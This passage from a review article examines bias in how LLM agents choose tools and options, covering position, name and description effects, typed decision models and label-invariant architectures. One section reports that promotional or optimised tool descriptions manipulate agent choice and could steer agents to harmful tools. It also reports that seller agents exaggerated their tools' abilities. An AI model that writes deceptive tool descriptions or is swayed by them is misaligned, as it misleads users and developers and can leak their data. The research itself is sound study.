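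Gemini used the tools less equally when the researchers scrambled the descriptions and argument text, whether or not they also scrambled the names. Its distance from equal use rose from 0.37 to between 0.42 and 0.43. The argument formats still differed, and the models evidently preferred some tools based on what was left. Developers therefore can't expect neutral names, or even meaningless descriptions, to make an agent indifferent between tools.

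The researchers also looked for features that predict a service's popularity, and they identify the similarity between the question and the service's description as the strongest predictor. The evidence for this is weak. Of the 21 correlations they report (seven features for each of three models), only two are significant at the 5% level, and about one would be expected by chance. Linear models using all seven features explained between 14% and 39% of the variation. The experiments that changed the descriptions directly are more convincing.

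Exposure during training is another possible cause. Blankenstein and colleagues further trained Qwen3-8B on 3.5 million tokens of articles, guides and notes that repeatedly mentioned one language-identification service. The service's share of the model's choices rose from 0.6% to 12.2% a third of the way through and reached 12.8% by the end. Text about a tool can therefore change how often a model picks it. But the service started near zero and still fell short of the 20% that an even split would give it, so we can't tell whether exposure alone could make a tool dominant.

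### Which part of a listing matters

Real services differ in many ways at once, but in *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?*, Li, Qiao and Gao (2026) gave models tools that differed in only one field: the server's name, the tool's name, the description or the argument schema. In a collection of 367,174 MCP tools, they found 169 email tools named `send_email`, with 78 different sets of arguments.

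They tested five recent models on five tasks, such as sending an email or placing an order, with 50 requests for each task and two, three or five tools to choose from. They balanced the order of the tools and analysed the choices with a conditional logit model, in which the probability of choosing the tool in place i is

Pr(i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ).

Here xᵢ is 1 if that tool has the more common form of the field (or, for descriptions, the fuller version) and 0 otherwise. β measures how strongly the model prefers this form, and γᵢ measures how strongly it prefers position i. This is the softmax formula, with a score that has one part for wording and one for position.

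A preference of β multiplies a tool's odds against each rival by e^β. Among the effects that were clearly different from zero, the median size was 3.82 for argument schemas and 1.48 for server names. Suppose position makes no difference and one of three tools has the preferred form. With β = 3.82, its odds are multiplied by about 46, so the model picks it 96% of the time. With β = 1.48, the factor is 4.4 and the model picks it 69% of the time.

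With three tools, the common schema clearly helped in 22 of 30 combinations of model and task, and a description that explained the arguments helped in 21. The tool's own name had a clear effect in only six. In BiasBusters, changing names also had less effect than changing descriptions.

When tools differed only in name, agents usually chose the first one listed. In the two-tool comparisons for placing an order, all five models did so in 92% to 100% of trials, whether the difference was in the server's name or the tool's name. *Gaming Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs* (Faghih, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found the same preference with two identical tools. GPT-4.1 called the first tool correctly in 80% of cases and the second in 14%, while Qwen2.5-7B called the first correctly in 77% of cases and the second in none. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026),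 which studied choices from lists, found that humans preferred early positions far more than most language models did.

Some of the models' preferences for argument names are sensible. When Li and colleagues renamed the `to` argument of an email tool to `recipient_id`, models chose that tool in only 1% to 10% of trials, compared with 35% to 51% when the new name was `receiver`. The name `recipient_id` suggests an account number, whereas the requests gave email addresses. The preference nearly disappeared after the researchers added the same descriptions to the corresponding arguments of both tools. As in the renaming experiments, a name mattered less when the description supplied the same information.

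These preferences can also cause failures. In another test, the user asked the agent to send a copy to a second person, and only one of the two tools accepted an address for the copy. All five models chose this tool in every valid trial, even when it came second. But when it also used the name `recipient_id`, three of the models chose it in only 53% to 67% of trials. In the remaining trials, they called the other tool, which couldn't send the copy.

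In BiasBusters, scrambling only the explanations of the arguments had the least effect of all the changes tested. This seems to contradict Li and colleagues' finding about schemas, but they changed the arguments' names and structure instead. They also turned off extended reasoning or set it to a minimum, so their results may not hold for agents that think for longer before they choose.

### Repeating an earlier choice

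In these experiments every question began a new conversation, but many agents carry out several tasks in one session. *Tool Selection Bias Amplifies in Multi-turn User–Agent Interactions* (ICML 2026) reports that a model tends to reuse the tool it chose earlier, even when other exchanges come in between, and that this can lead it to pick the wrong tool for a new request. The paper's remedy, TBFAIR, finds the small fraction of neurons that contribute to the bias and perturbs them, which reduces the repetition and preserves the model's ability to call tools.

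Repeatedly choosing the same tool can be reasonable. For example, an agent that created an appointment with one calendar service should normally use the same service to move it. Repetition becomes a problem when a tool stops working and the agent keeps calling it.

Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave an agent that arranges meetings three groups of interchangeable tools, only one of which worked at a time. Which group worked changed without warning during the session, and a call to either of the others returned only a failure message. The tools' names and descriptions stayed the same. The table compares how many turns each model completed when the current group kept working and when a group that had never worked before replaced it, in 16 runs each.

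| Model | Current group keeps working | A new group takes over |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 87% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 94% | 66% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 100% | 60% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 80% | 39% |

GPT-5.5 did best largely because it often called tools from several groups in the same turn, including the one that worked. Calling several groups at once protects an agent against unreliable tools but requires extra calls. The other models followed a fixed routine much more often, and in some runs they never found the new group.

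Ye then told the models to reuse the tool that had last succeeded and to switch groups after a failure. The share of turns in which a model failed to call a newly working group fell from 18% to zero for GPT-5.5 and from 36% to zero for DeepSeek. It fell only from 61% to 52% for Gemini, and it rose from 34% to 44% for MiMo. In the semantic bandit, models stayed with a poor option partly because its positive reward looked like a success. Here the failures were explicit, but Gemini and MiMo still didn't reliably switch away from the failing tools when told to.

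### Who can exploit the preferences

A vendor writes its own tool's description, and the agent usually has no other evidence of what the tool does. To measure how much the description's wording affects the agent's choice, Faghih and colleagues gave models two copies of the same tool, one with its original description and one with an edited description, and tested each pair in both orders.

Adding one promotional sentence to a copy of a tool led both GPT-4.1 and Qwen2.5-7B to call the copy correctly more than seven times as often as the original. Combining several edits raised this to more than 11 times. GPT-4.1 then called the edited copy correctly in 76% of cases and the original in 6%. The models completed the tasks about as often as before, so a developer who monitored only accuracy wouldn't notice the change.

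Rewriting a tool's description in a more professional or casual tone made little difference, but adding promotional claims made all ten models more likely to choose the tool. The model o4-mini, which reasons before it answers, was the most sensitive. The published version, *Tool Preferences in Agentic LLMs are Unreliable* (2025), extends the comparison to 17 models.

*ToolTweak* (2025) describes a program that repeatedly adjusts a tool's name and description to make agents choose it more often. This raised the tool's share of choices from around 20% to as much as 81%. The altered text also worked on models other than the one the program had used. Paraphrasing every description made use of the tools more equal, as did filtering out text to which a language model assigns a low probability.

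A vendor that earns money from each call is the most obvious beneficiary. An attacker could use the same methods to draw agents to a harmful tool, which would receive any data the agents sent. Position preference gives similar power to whoever orders the list, such as the marketplace or the application's developer.

Tool descriptions can mislead even when nobody intends to deceive. Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Toolflation*, set up markets of ten real tools that offer data from Amazon or Instagram. A separate agent wrote each tool's description and rewrote it every round, instructed only to get the tool selected more often. It could see a sample of the tool's real output, so it had some idea of what the tool could do. Buyer agents chose a tool for each of 360 questions from the descriptions alone. The researchers had already run every tool on every question, so they knew which choices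 would have succeeded.

Sellers built on all five models came to exaggerate what their tools delivered. With four of the models, the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers succeeded about as often as before. The sellers built on Gemini 3.8 Flash copied one another until their descriptions were nearly alike. Buyers then took the first tool on the list for 61% to 79% of questions, and their success on the Amazon questions fell from about 89% to about 30%. The exaggeration became mild again when one added sentence asked these sellers to claim only what their tools returned. In a real market, though, the vendor would decide whether to include that sentence.

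### Is equal use the right goal?

Shuffling the list before each request evens out the effect of position but leaves the preference for particular providers. To remove both, Blankenstein and colleagues propose having a small model, Qwen3-14B, pick out the tools that can handle the request, then having a program draw one of them at random. The main agent sees only that tool. With this method, GPT-4.1 mini's provider score fell from 0.34 to 0.11 and its position score from 0.42 to 0.08.

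The method depends on the filter. In a test with eight candidate tools per question, two to five of which were suitable, 99.6% of the tools the filter kept were suitable, but it kept only 89% of the suitable ones. It lost the most when exactly two tools were suitable. The reported figures imply that it then kept both in 54% of cases and only one in the other 46%, which left the program no choice to make. If the filter dropped the same tool each time, the other would get 73% of the calls (0.46 + 0.54/2). A biased filter can therefore bring back the preference that the random draw was meant to remove.

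A more basic objection is that equal use is the wrong standard when tools differ in quality, price or reputation. Suppose two weather services are equally accurate, but one charges one cent per call and the other three. Choosing between them at random costs an average of two cents per call, twice as much as always using the cheaper one. Blankenstein and colleagues define bias as favouring a tool for reasons unrelated to its usefulness, which allows for such differences, but their measure counts any departure from equal use as bias. They chose services that do the same job, but none of the seven features they examined covers price, speed or accuracy. Some of the preferences they found could therefore have happened to favour better services, and others worse ones.

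Equivariance is a better standard for such cases, because an agent that always calls the cheaper service, whatever its name or position, satisfies it. It requires equal use only when the tools' listings are the same apart from their labels.

Reputation is harder to judge because the label may be evidence. *Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) studies a similar problem in web search by swapping source names while keeping each item's content fixed. If an agent's preference follows the name, the label is clearly the cause. That preference is a mistake unless the source's reputation provides information that the content doesn't, such as how likely the content is to be correct.

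The markets Tang and colleagues studied show how much equal use can lower the success rate when tools only appear interchangeable. All ten Amazon tools are described as sources of Amazon data, but four couldn't answer a single question in the test. Choosing among the ten at random would succeed 28% of the time, while buyers who read the vendors' original descriptions succeeded 87% to 89% of the time. These buyers gave the most capable tool about 63% of their calls. With ten tools, that share alone puts the distance from equal use at 0.53 or more, but the uneven choice reflected a real difference in quality.

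This doesn't directly test the remedy in BiasBusters, which draws at random only from tools that pass a filter. At least one tool could answer 98% of the Amazon questions, so a perfect filter followed by a random draw would succeed 98% of the time. But a filter that reads only descriptions would probably let weak tools through once their sellers had exaggerated, and the random draw would then sometimes pick them. A model might learn from training to avoid degraded copies of a tool, but it would also need some sign of which copy was worse.

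Faghih and colleagues and Tang and colleagues therefore both propose giving agents records of what each tool has done, though neither group tested this. An agent with such records could choose the tool that performs best for the request, and choose at random only among tools that are about equally good. The records would have to measure performance, because counts of past use would carry old preferences forward. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, choices became concentrated on a few options when the lists were sorted by popularity and showed recommendation counts, although a preference for certain list positions may explain part of the effect.

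## When a name contradicts its definition, which does the model follow?

Whether a model follows the name or the definition depends on the model and the name. When researchers swapped the definitions of two options called "no" and "yes", one open model changed 77% of its answers. Jev, a commercial model designed for such choices, changed 33%. Both changed few answers when the options had neutral names. Other researchers removed the names from an open model's input so that it could not rely on them, but its accuracy fell on tasks where the names were informative.

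### Models that choose from declared options

A typed decision model takes a text, a question and a list of options, and returns a probability for each option without generating text. Each option has a name and usually a definition. For example, a company could ask which department should handle a customer's message, and include an option named `billing` with the definition "invoices, payments and refunds". An agent could use such a model to choose its next tool.

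TypeSafe AI released Jev, the best-known model of this kind, on 15 September 2026. *Typed Decision Models* (Tang and Zheng, 2026) reviewed 28 papers about such models that appeared within nine days. Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens. TypeSafe reports that it responds in 70 to 500 milliseconds, but has not published its architecture or training data.

Software can use the output directly because the answer is always one of the declared options. In the open versions, the model scores only the declared options and converts those scores into probabilities with softmax, so these options receive all the probability, whatever their scores. Even a model that scored options at random or ignored every definition would always return a declared option. Sun and Xu (2026), in *Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free*, never received an undeclared answer in their tests, even when the model chose the wrong option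 most of the time.

### Exchanging two definitions

Sun and Xu used 1,200 two-option questions, 300 for each of four office tasks. One task was to decide whether an invoice matched the purchase order and delivery record, and another was to decide whether a security alert was genuine. Each option had a definition written for the task. They then swapped the definitions of "yes" and "no" and changed nothing else.

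When a relabelling shuffles the names, the right answer is still the option with the right definition. A model that used only the definitions would never change its answer, while one that used only the names would change it every time.

The table shows the results for Laya, an open model. AUC is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen positive case, such as a genuine alert, a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. A perfect ranking has an AUC of 100%, and a random one has 50%.

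| Names | Answers changed | AUC before | AUC after |
|---|---|---|---|
| no / yes | 76.9% | 93.8% | 23.2% |
| false / true | 49.7% | 96.2% | 57.7% |
| absent / present | 47.8% | 94.5% | 54.3% |
| negative / positive | 48.3% | 82.6% | 75.8% |
| rejected / accepted | 45.8% | 90.8% | 63.6% |
| 0 / 1 | 6.5% | 94.2% | 92.4% |
| A / B | 6.0% | 94.2% | 94.1% |

Swapping "no" and "yes" lowered Laya's AUC far below 50%. The model was ranking the cases roughly in reverse rather than simply becoming unsure, and reversing its scores would give an AUC of about 77%. Swapping "negative" and "positive" changed nearly half the answers but mostly preserved the ranking, so it mainly made the model favour one answer more than before.

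The pair "no" and "yes" changed between 57% and 93% of answers in each of the four tasks. The effect of the other meaningful pairs varied much more, from 12% to 92%, so their averages are a poor guide to any particular task.

Sun and Xu also used random strings, such as `xg6a6` and `e97ce`, as option names. Swapping the definitions changed about as few answers as with 0 and 1, and the strings didn't lower accuracy. Laya could therefore match definitions to arbitrary names, and its errors came from the meanings of words like "no" and "yes".

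Jev showed a smaller effect on the same questions. Exchanging the definitions changed 32.5% of its answers when the names were "no" and "yes", and about 2% when they were neutral. Its AUC fell from 81.5% to 58.1%, which is close to chance rather than reversed. Jev sometimes answers identical requests differently, but this affected at most 1.3% of answers.

Ordinary language models are also inconsistent about whether they follow the name or the definition. Mohammadi, Vedula and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?*, shuffled definitions among the categories of four classification tasks and treated a drop in score as a sign that the model had used the definitions. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, GPT-4's average score fell only from 0.83 to 0.74 on a general reasoning task, but from 0.35 to 0.17 when sorting posts about mental health. It apparently relied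 more on its own understanding of the names when the categories were familiar.

Arguably, a contradictory request has no right answer. A person who saw the definition of "yes" beside the word "no" might well suspect a mistake and ask about it. When Mohammadi and colleagues gave GPT-4 plainly incorrect definitions in the reasoning task, it pointed out the conflict and declined to answer. A typed decision model cannot do this, because it can only distribute probability among the declared options. Requests in which the name and definition agree would provide better evidence of a fault in the model.

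### Adding and removing the name

Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2026), in *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models*, provide evidence on this question with a test called PolicyBench, in which the model chooses `escalate` or `hold` for support tickets generated from templates. Only the definitions of the two options state the rule, for example that a ticket should be escalated if the customer is on the Enterprise plan and asks for a refund. They also used 833 questions from ordinary classification tasks, such as judging whether a film review is positive, where the option names alone nearly determine the answer.

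Azizi and colleagues compared Laya with VON, another open model. Laya's software writes each option into the model's input as a name followed by a definition. VON's software writes only the definition, and uses the name afterwards to report the answer. They edited one expression in each program so that Laya no longer received the names and VON did, and left the models' weights unchanged. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the usual names, letters and misleading names, in that order.

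| Model | Input | PolicyBench | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laya | Name and definition | 74 / 89 / 84 | 85 / 80 / 14 |
| Laya, edited | Definition only | 89 / 89 / 89 | 81 / 81 / 81 |
| VON | Definition only | 85 / 85 / 85 | 85 / 85 / 85 |
| VON, edited | Name and definition | 88 / 91 / 83 | 86 / 85 / 23 |

When the model receives only definitions, renaming the options doesn't change its input, so their probabilities stay the same. Adding names to VON's input made it fail on the classification tasks in the same way as Laya.

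On PolicyBench, one version of Laya was 15 points less accurate with the usual names than with letters, even though those names didn't contradict the definitions. The names seem to have made it use the tickets less. With the usual names, 63% of its decisions were the same as when the ticket was blank, compared with 52% with letters. This version also scored higher with misleading names than with the usual ones, but misleading names lowered another version's score from 79% to 53%. A developer therefore can't predict from a name's meaning alone whether it will raise or lower a model's score.

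Removing informative names lowered Laya's accuracy on the classification tasks by four points. A model that sees only definitions, not names, can only guess if the caller leaves the definitions out.

Azizi and colleagues dispute that such failures come from the decision head, the part of the model that scores the options. They found a similar effect in ordinary language models with no such head when they compared the probabilities the models gave to the options' names. Labelling the options with letters raised accuracy on PolicyBench from 79% to 91% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 72% to 88% for Mistral-7B.

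Sun and Xu's evidence that scoring matters is a comparison between Laya and Open-Jev, another open model. Laya scores a single marker for each option, whereas Open-Jev averages over all the words in the name and definition, so a one-word name should count for less. Swapping the definitions of "no" and "yes" changed 80.5% of Laya's answers and 19.5% of Open-Jev's. Both figures include 600 extra questions whose definitions began with "no" or "yes", which exaggerates the effect. Open-Jev also changed 26% of its answers when the names were A and B, so the letters were not neutral for this model.

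The two explanations are partly compatible. A name can't affect a model that never receives it, and the edits show that having the name in the input accounts for the difference between Laya and VON. But they don't show why a model that receives both a name and a definition gives so much weight to the name. The scoring method may be part of the reason, although Laya and Open-Jev also have different base models. To isolate the effect of the scoring method, researchers would have to change only that in one model.

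Azizi and colleagues did not test Jev, and we don't know how its input presents the options. They suggest a simple check that works for any model, which is to ask the same question twice with different names but the same definitions and compare the probabilities. With Jev, the user would also have to repeat identical requests to see how much its answers vary even when the names stay the same.

Other safeguards are less useful. A sentence telling Laya that the names were arbitrary raised its accuracy on PolicyBench by 1.4 points, a tenth of the gain from using letters. Many applications accept a model's confident answers and pass the rest to a person or a stronger model, but misleading names can make this safeguard unreliable. On the classification tasks, such names reduced the AUC of Laya's confidence as a predictor of correct answers from 81% to 24%, so the model tended to be more confident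 when it was wrong.

A model that ignores names can still get negated questions wrong. Putting "Is it false that" before a yes-or-no question left VON's probabilities almost unchanged, so its accuracy fell from 74% on the original questions to 26% on the negated ones.

### Are neutral names safer?

Letters worked well as option names on PolicyBench but badly in Sun and Xu's test of 683 questions with between 3 and 16 options. Replacing the names with neutral letters, while keeping every definition, changed 52% of Laya's answers and cut its accuracy from 56% to 28%. On questions with 16 options, accuracy fell to 14%, the same as the share of those questions where the right option was listed first, so Laya may have been choosing largely by position. Sun and Xu treat the result as only a rough indication because accuracy was already low with the original names.

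Jev did much better with neutral names than Laya had when Bodner (2026) tested it in *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*. When every option had a definition, replacing readable names with meaningless identifiers lowered Jev's accuracy by 2.3 points on questions about user requests, legal clauses and tools. On six other decision models, the change ranged from a loss of 3.6 points to a gain of 0.4. Laya's collapse may therefore be specific to that model or to the questions it was asked. Readable names still did slightly better in most of Bodner's cases, presumably because they were informative and agreed with the definitions, so these results give no general reason to prefer neutral names.

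Without definitions, replacing names with meaningless identifiers lowered Jev's accuracy by more than 80 points. Bodner also invented 24 software tools with names such as "Mossgate Queue", which combine a made-up brand with a word for the tool's function. The function word alone worked about as well as the full name, while the brand alone gave an accuracy of 5.8%. Adding a one-line description to the full names raised accuracy by 25 points. On two datasets whose names were already clear, descriptions changed accuracy by a point or less. Elder and colleagues found a similar dependence on descriptions when they gave tools neutral names.

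### Letters and list order

Work on multiple-choice questions had already shown that language models are sensitive to labels. Chujie Zheng and colleagues reported in 2024 that reordering the options can change a model's answer, and that neither telling the model to avoid this bias nor having it reason step by step reliably removed it.

Option order can also change a typed decision model's answers. Song, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models*, asked two versions of Jev 1,700 difficult questions, each with the options in the original order, in reverse and in six random orders. Each option kept its identifier when it moved. Jev's accuracy stayed near 50% and varied by less than two points, but many individual answers changed. Jev 1.13 got 855 questions right in the original order, but got 231 of those wrong in at least one other order.

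Reversing the list changed Jev 1.14's answers on 409 of 1,700 questions, a flip rate of 24%. It lost 113 correct answers, gained 120, and switched from one wrong option to another on 176 questions, so its score rose by only seven questions. GPT-6.1-sol, an ordinary language model, had a flip rate of 10%. Random variation explains only part of these changes, since Jev lost far fewer correct answers when the original order was repeated eight times than when the list was reordered. Four of the six language models in the study kept more of their initially correct answers than Jev did.

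The direction of Jev's preference is less clear. *Consider, Then Choose* (2026) notes that Jev's documentation reports a lean towards the first option. In the two-option test described below, researchers found almost no lean on average.

Zhang (2026), in *Option Order and Labels in Jev-Style Visual Decisions*, found similar sensitivity in seven models that answer questions about images by choosing a letter. Reversing the options changed 3.5% to 36% of four Qwen models' answers on most datasets, and 30% to 45% on MMMU, a set of university-level questions. The letters stayed in place while the options moved, so a changed answer could reflect a preference for a letter or for a position. Zhang didn't swap names and definitions, so the study can't show which these models would follow.

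Correcting for label bias can remove useful information. A common correction divides each answer's probability by the model's average probability for that answer. On one set of everyday questions about images, these averages correlated strongly with how often each answer was right (0.83 to 0.86), so the correction made all four Qwen models slightly less accurate.

### Extra options and near-copies

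Names and order are not the only parts of a list that can affect a choice. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested whether adding an option changes Jev's relative preference between two others. They fixed their hypotheses and analysis in advance and made about 300,000 calls, mostly asking Jev to identify what a customer wanted. For each question, A is the right option and B is the wrong option that Jev found most plausible. They measured

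L = ln(P(A)/P(B)).

Every kind of added third option shifted L, which would stay unchanged under Luce's axiom. On questions where A and B each had at least a 5% probability, the typical shift was between 0.20 and 0.52 after allowing for random variation. Even an unrelated news topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability shifted L measurably. A shift of 0.3 would turn a probability of 70% into roughly 63% or 76%, which could change whether an application with a fixed threshold acts.

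Adding an option changed Jev's top choice less often. On one of the main datasets, most added options changed it on 5% to 6% of questions and a paraphrase of B changed it on 15%, compared with 1% for repeating the same request.

The paraphrase tests how Jev treats near-copies, like the red and blue buses. The table compares Jev's average probabilities with two predictions. One follows Luce's axiom, and the other assumes that the paraphrase and B split B's probability equally, taking nothing from A.

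| | A | B | Paraphrase of B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 66% | 34% | – |
| After | 64% | 24% | 12% |
| Luce's axiom | 49% | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Equal sharing | 66% | 17% | 17% |

Jev mostly avoided the problem of copies, since the right option lost only two percentage points. But it gave the original about twice as much probability as the paraphrase, so it didn't treat the two as fully equivalent.

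Kev-4B, an open model that scores each option separately, did the reverse. Adding options barely changed the odds between A and B, but adding a paraphrase of B substantially lowered A's probability. The bus example showed that no model can avoid both problems, so developers have to decide which matters more for their application.

Jev's shifts were at least as large when Rajput and colleagues replaced the option names with labels like "Option 37" and moved the original names into the descriptions, so the shifts don't depend only on names. They also grew with the length of the list, reaching about 1.0 with 255 options when the added options were unrelated to the question. In that case, accuracy fell from 85% to 81%.

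The researchers asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option so that its score wouldn't depend on the others. The scores hardly changed when they added options, but the highest-scoring option was right 8.7 percentage points less often than Jev's direct choice. With 128 options, the highest-scoring option was right 69% of the time, compared with 85% for the direct choice.

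## Can insensitivity to labels be built into a model's architecture?

Designers can build a network that cannot use the order of its options, so reordering them changes its output only by rounding errors. Names are harder to deal with. A program can replace each name with a fresh random vector, but the agent then has to learn what every option does from a description or by trying it. Some recent language models ignore order by design but still read names, which can mislead them.

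### Layers that cannot use order

Suppose a policy scores three options whose estimated rewards are 1, 4 and 2. An ordinary network layer has a separate weight for every pair of input and output, nine in all, so it can treat positions in the list differently. If it multiplies the first number by 5 and leaves the others alone, the scores are (5, 4, 2), and the policy picks the option worth 1. If the option worth 4 moves to the front, the rewards become (4, 1, 2) and the scores become (20, 1, 2), so the policy picks the option worth 4.

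Zaheer, Kottur and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Sets*, prove that such a layer is equivariant exactly when its outputs have the form

yᵢ = λxᵢ + γ(x₁ + x₂ + x₃),

followed by the same nonlinear function for every output. The layer now has two weights instead of nine. With λ = 2 and γ = −1, the rewards (1, 4, 2) sum to 7 and give the scores (−5, 1, −3). The reordered rewards (4, 1, 2) give (1, −5, −3), so the highest score follows the option worth 4. Layers of this kind stay equivariant when stacked, and the same two weights work for a list of any length.

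Some decisions need one answer for the whole list, such as whether to call any tool at all. For these, Zaheer and colleagues use the form ρ(Σφ(x)), which transforms each item separately, adds up the results and transforms the total. For example, let φ(x) be 1 if the reward x is above 3 and 0 otherwise, and let ρ output "call a tool" if the total is at least 1. The rewards 1, 4 and 2 give a total of 1 in any order. This form can express any invariant function of a set if the items come from a countable collection. *Advances in Set Function Learning* (2025) explains that, for continuous items and a set of fixed size, the form can approximate any continuous invariant function as closely as desired.

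A designer can also derive the shared weights mechanically. Van der Pol and colleagues take an arbitrary weight matrix W and average it over all the transformations g in a finite group:

S(W) = (1/|G|) Σ_g K_g⁻¹ W L_g.

Here L_g transforms the layer's input and K_g transforms its output. In the first example, the layer's weights were 5, 1 and 1, and averaging over the six orders replaces each of them with 7/3. This is also symmetrisation, but the program averages weights while building the network instead of shuffling labels at each task. The researchers applied the method to reflections and rotations, and their networks learned faster than ordinary ones on pole balancing, a grid world and the video game Pong.

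Transformers, the networks behind nearly all current language models, need no such averaging. Their main operation, attention, gives each item a weighted average of information from the other items, with weights that depend on how well the items match. A weighted average doesn't depend on the order of its terms, so attention alone is equivariant. Designers add information about order through positional encodings, which mark each token's place. Most language models also have a causal mask, which lets each token use only the tokens before it. Zhou and colleagues left both out of a transformer policy for a simulated robot. They trained it to move three cubes to assigned places, and it could then move up to six. An ordinary network failed to learn the task even with three cubes.

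### Shuffled inputs and shuffled outputs

In reinforcement learning, much of the work on agents with shuffled inputs follows a design that Tang and Ha published in 2021. Their agent receives sensor readings in an arbitrary order. Each reading goes to its own copy of a small network, and all copies share the same weights. Attention combines the copies' outputs into a fixed-size summary, which is the policy's only input.

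On a task of swinging a pole upright on a cart, this agent scored 472 with the sensors in their usual order and 471 with the order shuffled. An ordinary network's score fell from 593 to 38. The new agent scores lower than the ordinary network under the usual order because each copy needs some time at the start of an episode to identify its sensor. Tang and Ha also give every copy the agent's previous action, since a sensor's response to an action helps to identify the sensor.

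Pedersen and Risi (2022), in *Minimal Neural Network Models for Permutation Invariant Agents*, reduce the design to two requirements: no weight may be tied to a particular input, and the combined signal must not grow with the number of inputs. An average meets the second requirement as well as attention does. On a simpler pole-balancing task, their agent scored 482 even when the sensors changed order every five steps, while an ordinary recurrent network scored 23.

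They then shuffled the outputs as well, which was much harder. If all output units have the same weights and receive the same signal, they can differ only in their memory of what has happened so far. After a shuffle, that memory no longer matches what the outputs do, so the agent's next action is effectively random. A sensor provides evidence of what it measures at every step, but an output shows its effect only when the agent uses it. Pole balancing has two opposite actions, so one try reveals both. With ten different actions, an agent might need nine tries. The agent did well when the outputs were in a random order that stayed fixed for the episode, and worse the more often the order changed. Symmetrisation also needs the order to stay fixed while the agent learns what each output does.

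### Random vectors in place of action names

*In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Variable Action Spaces* (Sinii, Nikulin and colleagues, 2024) applies these ideas to the choice of actions. It builds on Algorithm Distillation, which trains a transformer to predict another agent's next action from records of that agent learning many tasks. The transformer can then improve at a new task from the history in its input, without any change to its weights. But its last layer has one output per action, so each output acquires a fixed meaning. The transformer performed worse when the researchers reordered or replaced the actions, and training it on reordered action sets didn't help.

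Their alternative, Headless-AD, removes that last layer and works in four steps:

1. At every training step, a program draws a random vector for each action. The vectors have length 1 and are at right angles to one another.
2. The program writes the history with these vectors in place of the actions, and puts the vectors of all available actions at the start.
3. The transformer outputs a single vector instead of a probability for each action.
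4. The program multiplies this output with each available action's vector (a dot product) and turns the results into probabilities with softmax.

Because the vectors change at every training step, the model gains nothing by memorising them and has to infer from the history what each one does. After training, the program draws one set of vectors and uses it for the whole evaluation.

The actions' vectors have to be at right angles, because otherwise an output that points exactly at one action can also raise the probability of another. Suppose three actions have the vectors (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and the model outputs (0, 2, 0). The dot products are 0, 2 and 0, so the second action gets a probability of 79% and the others 11% each. If the third action's vector were (0, 0.8, 0.6) instead, its dot product would be 1.6 and its probability would rise to 37%.

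Sinii and colleagues trained the model on bandits with 4 to 20 arms and tested it on up to 50. On a scale where 0 is random choice and 1 is Thompson sampling (the classical algorithm that produced the training records), it scored 0.97 with 20 arms and 1.02 with 50. Its score with 50 arms was 0.55 without the opening list of available actions, and 0.52 with random vectors that weren't at right angles.

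They also used a grid in which the agent has to find a hidden goal. The agent has 125 actions, each a sequence of three moves, and it was trained on only 50 of these actions. Headless-AD succeeded about 87% of the time, averaged over action sets that included reordered, new and mixed actions. Many of the sequences end in the same place, so some new actions had the same effect as familiar ones. The researchers therefore trained another model on actions that moved the agent zero, one or three cells and tested it on actions that moved it two. Performance dropped slightly but stayed far above chance.

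Sinii and colleagues describe the model as invariant to the order of actions by design. But the design removes only the actions' names, because the opening list still has an order and a transformer can usually detect it. The bandit experiment provides some evidence that the model didn't depend on this order. In 95% of the training problems the odd-numbered arms were better, yet the model did almost as well as Thompson sampling when the even-numbered arms were better.

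If there are more actions than dimensions in the vectors (512 in the grid experiment), some of the vectors must overlap. More seriously, the agent learns about an action by trying it, so it may do harm before it learns that the action is harmful.

*A Survey of In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2025) presents this method as a way to handle action sets that change after training. Other recent work has focused on covering more kinds of task. In *Vintix*, Polubarov, Lyubaykin and colleagues (2025) used Algorithm Distillation to train one model across several domains. *Vintix II* (2026) reports that such training had given limited performance on unseen tasks. It improves on this with a different training method and an output suited to continuous actions, such as the forces in a robot's joints. Continuous actions have no list of names to shuffle, so these advances don't directly address relabelling.

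### Language without a fixed vocabulary

In *Lexinvariant Language Models*, Huang, Zelikman and colleagues (2023) remove the fixed meaning of every symbol in a text. A model is lexinvariant if it gives a text the same probability after any one-to-one replacement of its symbols. If the symbols are letters, the model must give "a big banana" the same probability as "e cop cekeke", which has the same pattern of repetitions.

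Such a model can still predict text because the pattern gradually reveals what the symbols stand for. In a language with only two sentences, "babbbb" and "ababab", the text "aba" could begin either the second sentence or the first with its letters swapped, so the model gives "a" and "b" equal probability of coming next. After "abab", only the second sentence fits, so the next letter must be "a".

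In theory, one can turn any language model into a lexinvariant one by averaging its probabilities over all possible replacements, which is symmetrisation applied to text. Huang and colleagues prove that the average difference between the two models' predictions is at most ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, once the text is about

T = d/ε⁴

symbols long, times a factor that grows only slowly with d, 1/ε and 1/δ. Here d is the size of the vocabulary. Halving the permitted error therefore requires about 16 times as much text. Going from roughly 130 characters to the 32,000 word fragments of a typical vocabulary requires about 250 times as much.

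The researchers draw a random vector for each symbol at the start of every training text and keep it throughout. A small model trained this way on characters reached a perplexity of 3.38 after 511 characters, compared with 2.00 for an ordinary model. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely characters the model is choosing between. The gap closed much more slowly with 32,000 fragments, most of which never recur in a short text. The researchers also encrypted English by swapping letters and trained a small network to read the key from the model's internal state. It averaged 99.6% accuracy by the end of the text.

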